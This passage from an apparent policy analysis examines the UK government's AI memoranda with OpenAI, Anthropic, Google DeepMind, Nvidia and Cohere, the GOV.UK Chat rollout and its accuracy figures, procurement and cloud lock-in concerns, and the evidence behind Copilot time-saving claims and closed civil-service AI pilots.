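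GDS did not publish the split between the two, or say how many answers the 90% figure is based on. It also reported that GOV.UK Chat beat popular consumer assistants on questions about government, again without figures. Baroness Lloyd told peers that the assessment included "independent evaluation", but did not name the evaluators.

The tool answers 88% of the questions within its scope and declines the rest. If the 90% accuracy figure applies only to the questions it answers, then out of every 100 people with a suitable question, about 79 get a fully accurate answer, 9 get one that is wrong or incomplete, and 12 get no answer and so know to look elsewhere.

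On tax and benefits, an omission can be as costly as a mistake. A parent who asks how to claim Child Benefit might get the right steps but no mention of the tax charge on higher earners, and then face an unexpected bill. GOV.UK Chat links to its sources, but someone who doesn't know that a condition exists has little reason to check for it. ICAEW's *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026), from the professional body for chartered accountants, notes that the tool uses the tax authority's public guidance and not its more detailed manuals, which makes it less suitable for complicated questions.

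Ministers hope the tool will relieve call centres, some of which take about 100,000 calls a day, and cite research suggesting that it could answer up to half of callers' questions. If it answered 50,000 questions a day with a 10% error rate, 5,000 of those answers would be wrong or incomplete.

People also misread web pages, call handlers make mistakes, and some callers give up before anyone answers. The tool could have a 10% error rate and still leave the public better informed, but GDS's published results don't include error rates for people using the website or the phone, so readers can't make the comparison. The tool is probably good enough for a simple question about renewing a driving licence, but people making a decision about tax or a benefit claim are better off using it to find the right page and then reading that page.

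GDS also warns users that the tool makes mistakes and doesn't give advice. The UK government's press release for the launch, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, was less careful and promised "clear, reliable answers instantly".

### The rollout since March 2026

The Government Digital Service (GDS) made the tool available in the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 without publicity, and launched it officially on 14 May. In those seven weeks, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The tool's performance matched the pilot, and at the pilot's rates, up to about 1,300 of the answers would have been wrong or incomplete.

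At launch, the app had 563,000 registered users, well short of the "millions" in the press release's title, and they had to opt in to use the tool. At the beginning of July, the Government Digital Service (GDS) still counted the tool's users in "thousands" (*GOV.UK app one year of easier faster services in your pocket*, 2026). Its guidance on downloading the app calls the tool "experimental".

People without a suitable smartphone can't use the tool. Computer Weekly reported that the app needs a 2019 or later version of Android, and that some parts of it are hard to navigate with an external keyboard, which some disabled people rely on. The Government Digital Service (GDS) planned to start testing ways to offer the tool on the GOV.UK website later in 2026. GDS explained in *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) that it also wants the tool to carry out simple transactions and hand people over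 to departmental staff. These features would make it much more like the jobseekers' assistant, and the two may eventually merge.

### Why Anthropic had a pilot and OpenAI did not

Timing is part of the explanation. Seven months after signing with Anthropic, DSIT had no pilot of the assistant to report either, since bidding had closed only the day before. If Valliance had asked about Anthropic then, the answer might have been just as embarrassing. But Anthropic's pilot was nearly complete 13 months after its memorandum, while neither the government nor OpenAI seems to have announced a trial under theirs between July 2025 and early December 2026. Timing therefore explains DSIT's answer in March 2026 better than it explains the lack of an announced trial since then.

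The best-supported difference between the two agreements is that DSIT had its own service for the GOV.UK assistant. GDS had an app, a development team and an intended first group of users, and DSIT had set out phases and decision points by March 2025. The areas that DSIT and OpenAI named, such as justice and defence, belonged to other departments with their own plans and budgets. The Ministry of Justice, for example, bought its own ChatGPT licences.

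The competition may have mattered as much as either memorandum. DSIT opened it four weeks after signing with OpenAI, and wanted a company that trains its own models, as OpenAI does. Whether OpenAI bid is not public. If it bid and lost, GOV.UK has no OpenAI pilot partly because only one bidder could win. If it didn't bid, it passed up an obvious chance to help citizens "navigate public services", as its memorandum had put it.

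It is harder to say whether Anthropic's memorandum helped it win. Anthropic called the assistant "one of the first major outcomes" of its work with DSIT since signing. But companies could bid without a memorandum, and DSIT had agreed that signing one would not affect procurement. Anthropic may have learned what GDS wanted from the earlier talks, but OpenAI could have learned much the same by supplying the early versions of GOV.UK Chat.

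GDS's experience with Claude may also have influenced DSIT's choice of Anthropic. GDS was evaluating the model for GOV.UK Chat in the same autumn that the assistant's contract was due to begin, and its staff may have come to trust it. This is a guess, because DSIT has not published the scores or its reasons.

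## Other company agreements and dependence on a few suppliers

By March 2026, the government had signed AI memoranda with five companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the chipmaker Nvidia, and Cohere, which makes language models for businesses. An MP had asked how many of DSIT's AI memoranda were with companies headquartered in the UK. In a reply published by Parallel Parliament, Narayan gave no number but wrote that all five had a "significant office presence or headquarters" in the country.

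Strictly speaking, probably none of the companies that have these agreements with the UK government is British. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia are American and Cohere is Canadian. Google DeepMind has its head office in London, but the legal party to its memorandum is its owner, Google LLC of Mountain View, California.

### Google DeepMind

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), published on 11 December, is more careful than the agreement OpenAI signed in July. It runs for 36 months, until about December 2028, whereas the OpenAI agreement has no end date. It also covers data, which the OpenAI agreement never mentions, and bars the two sides from processing personal data between them without a separate data sharing agreement.

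Several of DeepMind's undertakings are specific enough for an outsider to check:

- British scientists will get "priority access" to four named tools, including AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA, and the weather forecasting model WeatherNext.
- The AI Security Institute will get priority technical access to DeepMind's most advanced models.
- DeepMind "will seek to" develop a version of Gemini, its language model, based on the national curriculum for England.

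Neither side defined "priority", so it is unclear whom British scientists would be ahead of, or by how long. Even so, these commitments are firmer than anything OpenAI agreed to.

The commitments on public services are much weaker. DSIT and DeepMind will "explore high-impact solutions", DeepMind "may" lend engineers to departments, and Google will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer. As in the OpenAI agreement, the parties did not agree to any pilot in a public service.

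The agreement on security led to a separate research memorandum, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) signed with Google DeepMind the same day. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists two initial topics: monitoring the step-by-step reasoning that models write out before they answer, and AI's effect on the economy. The two teams had already worked together for two years, and the monitoring work continued an earlier project.

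The most tangible part of the December announcement was an automated research laboratory. According to UKTN's *Google DeepMind to open automated lab in expanded UK partnership* (2025), researchers there would use robotics and Gemini to develop new superconductors, which might go into computer chips. But the memorandum mentions automated laboratories only in general terms, as facilities the two sides will help to launch in the UK. When a peer asked how the government would keep the laboratory safe and accountable, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied on 2 February 2026 that it was "an independent Google DeepMind initiative" and that the government was not involved in running it.

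Narayan nevertheless cited the laboratory in March as evidence that companies with memoranda were expanding in Britain, and said it would open that year. DeepMind does not appear to have announced the laboratory's opening by early December 2026.

Another peer asked in February whether the government had fully implemented the memorandum, and who would oversee access to datasets. Parallel Parliament's *DeepMind* (2026) records Baroness Lloyd's answer on 25 February that implementation was under way but "still in its early phases for many commitments", including the datasets. She did not say who would oversee access. Her answer was reasonable at the time, because the three-year programme was only eleven weeks old. There seems to have been no fuller account since, although a third of the three years has now passed.

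DeepMind also promised to support the Tech Prosperity Deal between the UK and the US, partly through the work in the memorandum. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) says the deal was "reportedly, on ice" by July 2026. DeepMind's other commitments do not depend on it. The AI Security Institute's access to models is more exposed to American policy, as the White House showed in September when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their models.

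### Nvidia and Cohere

Nvidia signed two memoranda on 9 June 2025, neither mainly about public services. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI and Advanced Connectivity* (2025) concerns research on using AI in telecoms networks, including 6G, the next generation of mobile technology. Nvidia "intends" to give a group of universities access to its simulation tools, computing power and training.

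In the other, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI skills* (2025), Nvidia intends to support the government's aim of improving the workforce's AI skills over five years. The ideas include workshops, online courses and professional certificates. Nvidia and DSIT did not say how many people they would train. Both texts openly leave the important decisions, on "resource commitments and timelines", to later agreements.

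The Cohere agreement followed a week later. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025), Cohere agreed to give its latest models and expert help to researchers on two government fellowship programmes, one that teaches AI skills to specialists in other fields and one that brings AI researchers to the UK from abroad. The parties also agreed to explore uses of AI in defence.

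Unlike the OpenAI memorandum, this one mentions pilots. Future work "may involve" the Government Digital Service and the Incubator for AI, a team of government engineers, to "develop and pilot AI tools across departments". The wording commits nobody to a pilot, but it shows that DSIT could mention pilots in such a document if it chose to.

There is little public evidence of what came of the agreements with Nvidia and Cohere. Narayan's March answer counted both companies among the five but described no work with them. Nvidia's technology has since spread in British AI, but mostly through routes other than its agreement. Nvidia's own account, *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*, describes government-supported start-ups that work with the company. One of them, Cosine, is training a coding model on Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer.

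### Do the memoranda avoid procurement rules?

Privacy International, a group that campaigns on surveillance and data, reported in *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* (May 2026) that DSIT's representatives call partnerships with AI suppliers "collaborations" and not "procurement". They said they meant to scale up the tools instead of using them off the shelf. That is a poor reason, since a department that pays a company to adapt a tool is still buying something.

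Procurement law applies when a public body contracts for goods or services in return for payment or another financial benefit. A memorandum like OpenAI's or DeepMind's does not oblige the company to supply anything or the government to pay for anything, so there is no purchase to put out to tender. Any later purchase must follow the usual rules, even if the project is called a pilot.

The government also uses the term "memorandum of understanding" for commercial arrangements, so some confusion is understandable. *Artificial intelligence solutions*, a page from GCA, the government's central buying agency, advertises "Technology Memorandum of Understandings" that help public bodies get better deals from technology companies. DSIT's agreements with AI developers, however, do not set prices.

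The charge is therefore legally wrong, but early contact can still favour a supplier. A company that regularly talks to officials learns what they need before they write the tender. Officials who have seen only one product may write its features into their requirements. And if staff have used the product for months, a rival has to be good enough to justify retraining them.

The Ministry of Justice's purchase of ChatGPT is the closest example, because a pilot of the product was already running. DSIT's competition for unpaid work on the GOV.UK assistant shows that suppliers understood the value of going first. In its briefing for members, techUK told large AI firms that the work was a chance to "establish the template for AI-powered public services globally".

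An early start does not guarantee anything, though, as OpenAI found when the Government Digital Service replaced its model in GOV.UK Chat with Anthropic's.

DSIT seems to have taken the procurement problem more seriously by the time it signed with DeepMind. The UK government's agreement with OpenAI deals with procurement in a single awkward sentence in its closing clause. In the DeepMind agreement, DSIT wrote that taking part would "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company or its affiliates in any competition, and that neither side intended to do anything that could create a conflict of interest in later purchases.

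However, under the same document, Google would explore a "Gemini for Government" offer and might lend its engineers to departments. An engineer on loan could help a department work out what it needs, and Google could then bid to provide it. The clause is a statement of intent, and DSIT did not explain who would check for such conflicts of interest. DSIT could reduce the risk by giving every bidder the information that Google's staff had received, or by keeping those staff out of decisions about what to buy.

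Free products raise a similar problem. Global Government Forum's *Troubling or trusted* reports that the government did not hold a tender for its separate July 2025 agreement with Google Cloud, under which the company would give the public sector free technology and teach civil servants to use AI. But departments can hold competitions for unpaid work, as the one for the GOV.UK assistant shows, and doing so more often would answer much of the criticism.

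### Lock-in to models and to cloud services

Swapping one language model for another can be fairly easy, as the Government Digital Service found. Leaving the cloud company that provides the model is usually harder. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are not on the government's lists of approved suppliers, so departments commonly use their models through Amazon, Microsoft or Google cloud services. Departments may also keep their data and run other software on those services.

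The dependence on these companies is much older than the memoranda. The Next Web (2026), citing an analysis by Computer Weekly, reported that 95% of central and local public bodies spent money on the largest cloud providers in 2023/24. Including software that runs on those providers' systems raises the figure to 99% of more than 1,100 organisations. Major technology suppliers received £17.7 billion, of which £9.9 billion went to the largest cloud providers or their resellers. The competition regulator found that Amazon and Microsoft had entrenched market power in cloud services, but it accepted voluntary commitments from them instead of imposing binding rules.

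Neither Amazon nor Microsoft is among the five companies with AI memoranda. Cancelling all the memoranda would therefore do little to reduce the deepest form of lock-in. A department that wants to be able to leave a supplier would do better to negotiate exit terms in its cloud contracts and test its tools with more than one model.

### What ministers said about competition and British firms

Another MP asked in March 2026 what assessment DSIT had made of how concentrating its AI partnerships on a few large American companies affects competition. Narayan did not mention any assessment in his answer. He described what the government was doing for British companies, including a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund and more public computing power, and pointed to the independent competition authorities.

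These measures may help British companies grow, but they do not necessarily make the state or the companies less dependent on a few suppliers. For example, a start-up can take money from the fund and still train its model on Nvidia's chips.

On access to government contracts, Narayan cited DSIT's AI Commercial Strategy, which is meant to help officials choose the best way to source AI for each need while encouraging experiments and supporting smaller British firms. This idea goes back to the Action Plan, which, as the procurement law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells noted, called for a consistent framework for deciding whether to build a tool, buy one or run an innovation challenge (Sanchez-Graells, in *The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*). The plan also called for speeding up procurement for pilots rather than bypassing it, through "fast light-touch procurement" followed by robust evaluation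 and published results.

According to The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*, MPs on the Public Accounts Committee reported concerns that a few large companies dominate the AI market and that the government's buying methods do not get the best from other suppliers. They called the planned framework "critical" to a healthy market and to value for money.

Narayan gave no figures to show whether the strategy was working. DSIT had set a 40% target for small and medium-sized firms, covering the department and its agencies up to 2027/28. The target is not specific to AI, and the firms need not be British. It is unclear how the government will apply it now that DSIT's functions are spread over several departments.

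DSIT had tried another approach in a competition that asked bidders for a working prototype. techUK (2025) reported that the scoring explicitly rewarded large AI developers for bidding with smaller British companies. Joint bids could give British firms work and experience they would not get by bidding alone. But if the large developer supplies the model and the small firm installs it, the government still depends on the developer.

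### Ten of eleven tools at the Cabinet Office

In November 2026, a freedom of information reply showed that ten of eleven AI tools at the Cabinet Office relied on models from American companies. The department withheld its continuity plans, which would set out what happens if a supplier stops providing the service.

The figure covers only one department, though the Cabinet Office is an important one because it took over responsibility for AI in the public sector in July. The figure also counts tools, so a program with a dozen users counts as much as one that everybody has open all day. A department can change its total by deciding whether to list the AI features in its ordinary office software. A tool built mostly by civil servants may still rely on an American model, as Consult does.

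The suppliers probably include companies with memoranda. A Guardian article of June 2025, archived in News Sniffer's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears about reliance*, reported that the Humphrey tools for civil servants ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three companies now have agreements with the government, but Google DeepMind signed its memorandum six months after that article, so in its case, at least, the government was using the models before the agreement.

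What would happen if access ended largely determines how much this dependence matters. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026) reports that MPs on the Commons science and technology committee had warned in July that Britain's AI strategy might rely on continued access to models under American control. Ten out of eleven would be a minor concern if the Cabinet Office could switch to another model within a day, but a serious one if switching took six months. The continuity plans might show which is closer to the truth. Withholding them can be justified, because they could show an attacker where a service is weakest, but the department could still publish how long it expects a switch to take and whether it has ever tried one.

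### More than 280 deals without competition

On 10 November the Good Law Project, a campaign group that brings legal cases, reported that public bodies had signed more than 280 deals to buy AI, worth more than £500 million, without any competitive process since Labour came to power in July 2024. Another 42 deals had involved only limited competition. The group's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026) uses data from Sell to State, a company that tracks public contracts, and covers councils and other public bodies as well as central government.

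Sell to State identified AI contracts by searching their descriptions for words such as "AI", "LLM" and "ChatGPT". This method misses some contracts, including two large ones with the data company Palantir, because their descriptions lacked the keywords. It also includes some that are hardly about AI. The biggest contract in the data is for a "National School" at which KPMG and Ernst & Young will train civil servants in digital skills and AI, but also in leadership and management.

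The data also exclude long-term agreements with suppliers that the government has approved in advance. The Good Law Project therefore calls its total conservative, which is fair with respect to missing contracts. Departments often buy access to language models through such agreements. For example, the Ministry of Justice bought its ChatGPT licences from an approved reseller, so they would presumably not appear in the data.

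Public bodies did not have to put 60% of the contracts out to tender, because those contracts fell below the legal thresholds. The Good Law Project describes these thresholds as very high, ranging from £207,720 for bodies such as councils to £5,193,000, and concludes that contracts worth millions needed no competition. But the top figure is for defence and security "works", which in procurement law means construction, so it would rarely apply to software.

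If 60% of the 280 contracts were worth at most the lower threshold of £207,720 each, those 168 contracts came to no more than about £35 million. The remaining 110 or so would then account for more than nine-tenths of the £500 million, at an average of over £4 million each. This is rough because some services have other thresholds, but it suggests that the small contracts are not the ones to worry about.

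The law permits direct awards of larger contracts in certain circumstances, such as when only one supplier can do the work. The Good Law Project did not show that any of these awards was unlawful, and the Cabinet Office did not explain why there were so many. A good next step would be to check the justification that the public body gave for each of the largest contracts.

The Good Law Project names OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the recipients. It does not give the number or value of their contracts, so its data do not show whether companies with memoranda win more work without competition than others do. Its two detailed examples concern other suppliers. The National School went to consultancies, and a £12 million contract for a military AI platform went to Adarga, a British start-up.

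The figures weaken the idea that the government needs memoranda to get round procurement rules, because public bodies already have several legal ways to buy AI without a full competition and often use them.

### The poll behind the 84% figure

Global Government Forum's 2025 article argued that such partnerships could strengthen the public's impression that AI in government means handing power to private companies. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* presented a result from a poll by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, as showing that 84% were concerned about the government's partnerships with large technology companies. On that reading, the poll seems to support the article's argument.

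The question was about something slightly different. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 84% were worried that the government would put the technology industry's needs before the public's "when regulating AI". Imogen Parker is an associate director at the institute, so her wording is probably closer to the question people answered. That wording concerns how the government makes rules for AI companies and does not mention buying their products or signing agreements with them.

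The survey questioned a good sample of 1,928 adults, chosen to represent the UK population, in late 2025. *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates* (Hersey, 2025) reported the results on 5 December, six days before the government published its agreement with DeepMind. Few respondents are likely to have had any particular memorandum in mind. A high proportion of people also tend to say they are worried when asked about something undesirable.

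Another question in the same poll is more relevant to dependence on foreign suppliers. Parker reports that less than a quarter of people disagreed that the government should prioritise supporting British AI companies, even if that meant not using more powerful products from abroad. She does not say how many agreed or had no firm view, so the level of support for such a policy is unclear from her report.

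## Government AI trials run without the memorandum

DSIT ran no trials under its memorandum with OpenAI, but civil servants were testing AI on a large scale outside it. The biggest trial ran from 30 September to 31 December 2024, ending more than six months before the two sides signed. The Government Digital Service (GDS) gave 20,000 staff in twelve public bodies, including DSIT, licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs.

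GDS wrote that Copilot runs on "large language models" without saying whose. At the time, Copilot relied mainly on OpenAI's GPT models, so DSIT officials had almost certainly tried OpenAI's technology months before Kyle signed anything with the company. But they used it as a Microsoft product under a Microsoft licence, so nobody would have called it an OpenAI trial.

### How GDS arrived at 26 minutes

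The Government Digital Service (GDS)'s *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported the best-known result, an average saving of 26 minutes a day per user. The figure relies on users' own estimates, since nobody timed them. Near the end of the trial, GDS asked users to choose a band for their average daily saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" up to "more than an hour". It received 7,115 responses, took the middle of each band, counted the top band as 60 minutes and worked out the average. About 17% had noticed no clear saving, and more than a third reported saving over half an hour.

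Saving 26 minutes a day adds up to about 13 working days a year. In its announcement, which Microsoft republished as *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly two weeks*, the government said this was like giving 1,130 people "a full year back". It seems to have reached that figure by multiplying 13 days by 20,000 users and dividing by about 230 working days a year.

According to a note to the announcement, the savings were "averaged across the full cohort of 20,000 individuals", but only about a third of them had answered the survey. Respondents were also keener on Copilot than the rest. Just 2% had never used it, whereas about 20% of all licence holders were inactive in a typical month. If the inactive fifth saved nothing and everyone else saved 26 minutes, the average falls to 21 minutes and the figure of 1,130 people falls to about 900. Even that estimate assumes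 active users who didn't answer the survey saved as much as those who did.

In a written statement to UK Parliament (2025), the government called the methodology "robust", but GDS warned that the savings were self-reported and that it could not tell how people had spent the time they saved.

### What two departments found

Two of the twelve bodies published their own evaluations. The Department for Business and Trade based *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) mainly on diaries in which staff recorded each use of Copilot over a week. In *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions compared users with colleagues who had no licence.

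| | GDS | Business and Trade | Work and Pensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 | 3,549 |
| Main evidence | 7,115 survey responses | 300 diaries | Surveys of 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users |
| Time saved | 26 minutes a day | From 1.3 hours for drafting a document to a loss of 0.6 hours for scheduling | 19 minutes a day |
| Effect on output | Not measured | No evidence of higher productivity | Users rated the quality of their own work higher |

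The Department for Business and Trade asked how long each task had taken and how long it would have taken without Copilot. Unlike GDS, it counted the time as a loss if someone threw away what Copilot produced or did a task only because they had Copilot.

Multiplying the department's average savings by the number of tasks in the diaries gives nearly an hour a day per person before these corrections and about 24 minutes after them. The corrected figure is close to GDS's 26 minutes, so the two studies' estimates of time saved differ less than press coverage of the Copilot trials might suggest. The main difference is in the conclusions drawn from those estimates.

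The department also watched eleven people do short tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot. Copilot users summarised reports in under 13 minutes, against almost 42 for the others, and their summaries were better. They made slides nearly eight minutes faster but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, against 5 for the others. In Excel, Copilot users were slower and less accurate.

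The problem with self-reported savings is clearest for emails. In the diaries, staff estimated that Copilot saved them 0.2 hours (about 12 minutes) per email, but in the observed sessions it saved 13 seconds. Eleven people are far too few to settle the matter, and the test emails may have been easier than real ones, but the gap is very large.

The Department for Work and Pensions had the best design of the three because it compared Copilot users with non-users, which gave some idea of what would have happened without Copilot. It asked both groups how long they spent on eight routine tasks and adjusted for differences in grade, age, job and other characteristics. The estimated saving was 10 to 12 minutes, rising to 19 minutes after the department also adjusted for people's interest in AI.

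The department adjusted for people's initial interest in Copilot, reasoning that enthusiasts might spend longer on some tasks anyway, perhaps because they like experimenting, and that a simple comparison would hide part of Copilot's benefit. That is possible, but the adjustment nearly doubled the result and depends on one of the least reliable measures in the study. The department measured initial interest only after people had been using Copilot for months, and it acknowledges that the experience may have influenced their answers.

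The 19-minute figure is also hard to interpret. The department presents it as the daily saving "across 8 routine tasks", but it matches the average of its eight estimates, which range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for finding information. Those estimates add up to more than two and a half hours a day, which is implausible because only 30% of users said Copilot saved them even one hour. The figure looks like an average saving per task, so it probably isn't directly comparable with GDS's 26 minutes.

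The department's evaluation also conflicts with the government's publicity about whether frontline staff had access to Copilot. The evaluation says that frontline staff, such as those in jobcentres, had no access during the trial. But the June 2025 announcement quotes a "DWP Work Coach involved in the trial" who used Copilot to help a self-employed woman find new clients. Work coaches are normally jobcentre staff, and neither document explains the discrepancy.

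### Time saved and work done

People who report a time saving have to estimate how long the task would have taken without the tool, and volunteers who hope to keep their licences have a reason to overestimate. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 77% of users were "extremely interested" in an extension, and the department warned that this might have influenced their answers.

Even an accurate figure for time saved would not show that the government had got more done. Some staff at the Department for Business and Trade told interviewers that they spent the saved time on more strategic work, while others went to training sessions or took a lunchtime walk. These may be good uses of the time, but they do not necessarily produce more or better decisions. Savings may also come two or three minutes at a time, which is harder to use than a free half-hour. If a quick draft contains mistakes, a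 colleague may spend as much time correcting it as its author saved.

The Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that time savings had raised productivity. Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement, though only six of them were interviewed. Productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation, and the department collected little data that could have revealed a gain, so its finding doesn't show that Copilot failed to produce one.

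GDS could have run a better test without much difficulty. It had far fewer licences than there were civil servants, so it could have allocated some by lottery and compared the winners with the losers. The output of policy advisers is hard to measure, but many officials process claims, answer letters or register companies, and a department can count how many of these tasks they complete and how many contain errors.

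The Department for Business and Trade gave about 30% of its licences to randomly chosen staff to make its sample more representative, not to measure output. Those staff returned diaries at roughly half the rate of volunteers, which suggests that an all-volunteer trial might produce quite different results.

Most later trials and surveys have the same weakness of relying on participants' own reports. In one trial, more than 1,000 technical staff in 50 public bodies used AI coding assistants from Microsoft and Google and reported saving an average of 56 minutes a day, according to *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* (Markson, 2025).

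Dunton (2026), in *People Survey 2025*, reported that about a quarter of respondents to the autumn 2025 survey of the whole civil service said AI saved them at least an hour a week. *Quarter of civil servants say AI saves them at least an hour*, from Government Transformation, put the share at DSIT at 57%. The average saving of 26 minutes a day in GDS's Copilot trial would be more than two hours a week. The comparison is unfair to Copilot, because many survey respondents presumably had only a free assistant or none, but it is a reason not to apply the trial's average to every civil servant.

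Office Watch, a newsletter for users of Microsoft's software, reports in *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?* that a similar figure, a claimed saving of 43 minutes a day, helped to justify a Copilot deal of around £120 million for the NHS. A freedom of information request showed that the claim came from 86 self-selected case studies in a report by a firm that sells Copilot rollouts.

### The Public Accounts Committee's questions

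On 5 March 2026 Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, chair of the Public Accounts Committee, challenged the 26-minute figure in a letter to the Cabinet Office, *AI efficiencies* (House of Commons, 2026). Clifton-Brown, whose committee of MPs examines government spending, asked how officials had calculated the "curiously specific" number. He presumed that it was a self-reported average and might not represent the time actually saved.

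He was right, and GDS had published the method nine months earlier. He also asked harder questions about money, including how time savings would turn into benefits for the public sector and whether the benefits would exceed the cost of licences, training, security and maintenance.

The published evaluations did not establish whether Copilot was value for money. In the GDS evaluation, 85% of users agreed that it was good value for their organisation, but they were not paying for it. The Department for Business and Trade was still working on a value-for-money assessment when it published its results. The break-even point may well be low, as it was for the Ministry of Justice's ChatGPT licences, but only if officials do something useful with the time they save.

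DSIT's permanent secretary replied on 23 March (DSIT, *Letter from Permanent Secretary of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2026), which was the committee's deadline and the day UKTN published its article on the OpenAI memorandum. By then the government had spent nine months using the 26-minute figure as evidence that AI works. DSIT cited that figure and the 56 minutes for programmers in an answer to MPs, published in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector*.

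### The closure of Redbox, Parlex and Caddy

The government was also building its own tools, including the Humphrey set, parts of which ran on OpenAI's models. In spring 2026 it closed several of them. Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, told the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee about the closures in a letter, reported in Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026). The closed tools were:

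- Redbox, which helped civil servants summarise policy and prepare briefings
- Parlex, which searched and analysed decades of debates in Parliament
- Caddy, a chatbot for advisers at the charity Citizens Advice
- Medguard, a support tool for pharmacists

Development continued on Consult, which sorts responses to government consultations, and on Extract, which turns old planning documents into digital data. Murray wrote that the closed pilots had shown how AI can make work more efficient, but that "several of these are now superseded by more modern, widely available platforms". The teams would move on to problems in areas such as social housing and education.

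Government engineers had little reason to keep maintaining Redbox, their own general assistant, once officials had commercial alternatives. In January 2025 a small number of Scotland Office officials had access to Redbox for summarising information (Murray, *Scotland Office*, 2025). Three months later, the Department for Work and Pensions gave all its staff the free version of Copilot, which can also summarise and draft. By June 2026, MPs were told, departments were providing officials with approved commercial-grade tools (Murray, *Department for Culture, Media and Sport*, 2026).

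However, Murray said only "several" and did not say which. Caddy helped staff at a charity, who do not necessarily have the assistants that civil servants use, and a pharmacist may need something more specialised than a general chatbot. The decision to close these two may have had more to do with priorities than with better products on the market.

Closing a pilot is reasonable when something better becomes available, and engineers who spent a year on Redbox probably became better judges of suppliers' products. But as a customer for a finished product like Copilot, the government has less control over the model. Its engineers could in principle swap the model behind a Humphrey tool, whereas Microsoft makes most such choices for Copilot.

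In the same letter, Murray announced a pause in the Digital Sourcing Strategy, which was supposed to explain when the government should build technology and when it should buy it. The government therefore made several build-or-buy decisions before publishing its policy on them.

DSIT told MPs that early trials of Consult, one of the surviving tools, showed a "significant reduction" in processing time, but gave no figures in that answer. Speed is easier to test than quality, but an evaluation also needs to check whether Consult finds the same themes as experienced officials reading the same responses, and whether it misses unusual points made by only a few people, which consultations are partly meant to uncover.

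### Old systems, poor data and scarce skills

A common explanation for slow progress is that the government's technology, data and workforce are not ready for AI. The usual source is the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (March 2025), which found "few examples of successful at-scale adoption across government" (TechMarketView, 2025) and named outdated technology and a shortage of skills among the barriers. According to the IET, a professional body for engineers, 70% of government bodies reported difficulty recruiting and keeping staff with AI skills.

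DSIT promised to act on the committee's recommendations, but on 18 May 2026 its permanent secretary, Emran Mian, wrote that most of the work would be late. Beyond the Vote, a website that follows Parliament, gives the new dates in its summary of the letter, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

| Task | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Measure what old systems cost | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
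| Track the money meant for replacing them | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| Improve the framework for buying AI | January 2026 | September 2026 |
| Strengthen digital leadership and reporting | June 2026 | December 2026 |
| Report on the skills gap | March 2026 | Completed 11 May 2026 |

Mian blamed the first delay on the time needed "to put sufficient resource in place". DSIT was therefore late in measuring one barrier to AI partly because it lacked the staff, which supports the committee's diagnosis.

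Three days later, DSIT said it could not use its 2024 data to rank the government's worst old systems because the data were incomplete and out of date, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). In October the government told MPs that its financial systems could not produce annual figures for spending on digital projects, and it promised a plan by the end of 2026 for a taskforce on old systems, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026).

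Progress on skills was hard to see. Digital specialists made up 5.5% of the civil service in April 2025, according to Clifton-Brown's letter. In July 2026, Mian (2026) put the share at "approximately 5%", against a goal of 10% by 2030. The civil service employs about half a million people, so it would need roughly 25,000 more specialists to reach that goal. One of the government's main schemes aims for 2,000 apprentices by 2030, according to Beyond the Vote. Mian also admitted that the government had no clear forecasts of its demand for AI skills, and wrote that departments decide their own digital goals and investments.

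All this makes it harder to change how a public service works. An AI agent updating a benefit claim has to read the claimant's records, which may be in several old databases that cannot exchange information. Someone then has to connect the databases, keep them secure and correct errors in the data, which is slow and expensive even with plenty of specialists.

The explanation is much less persuasive for pilots of writing and research assistants. GDS gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants despite the same databases and shortage of specialists, and within about a month 83% of licence holders were using it. Copilot needed only the documents and emails that staff could already open. Old technology did not prevent the trial, though GDS found that departments had to put substantial effort into training and support.

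In June 2026, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* identified "hype" as another barrier, alongside old systems and dependence on suppliers. It argued that optimistic projections, such as a "supposed" £45 billion a year in savings, damage the government's credibility and encourage civil servants to think that over-optimism will be rewarded. The Copilot announcement had presented the 26 minutes as part of the push for that £45 billion. Officials have less reason to design trials that could produce disappointing results if ministers publicise the most flattering number within months.

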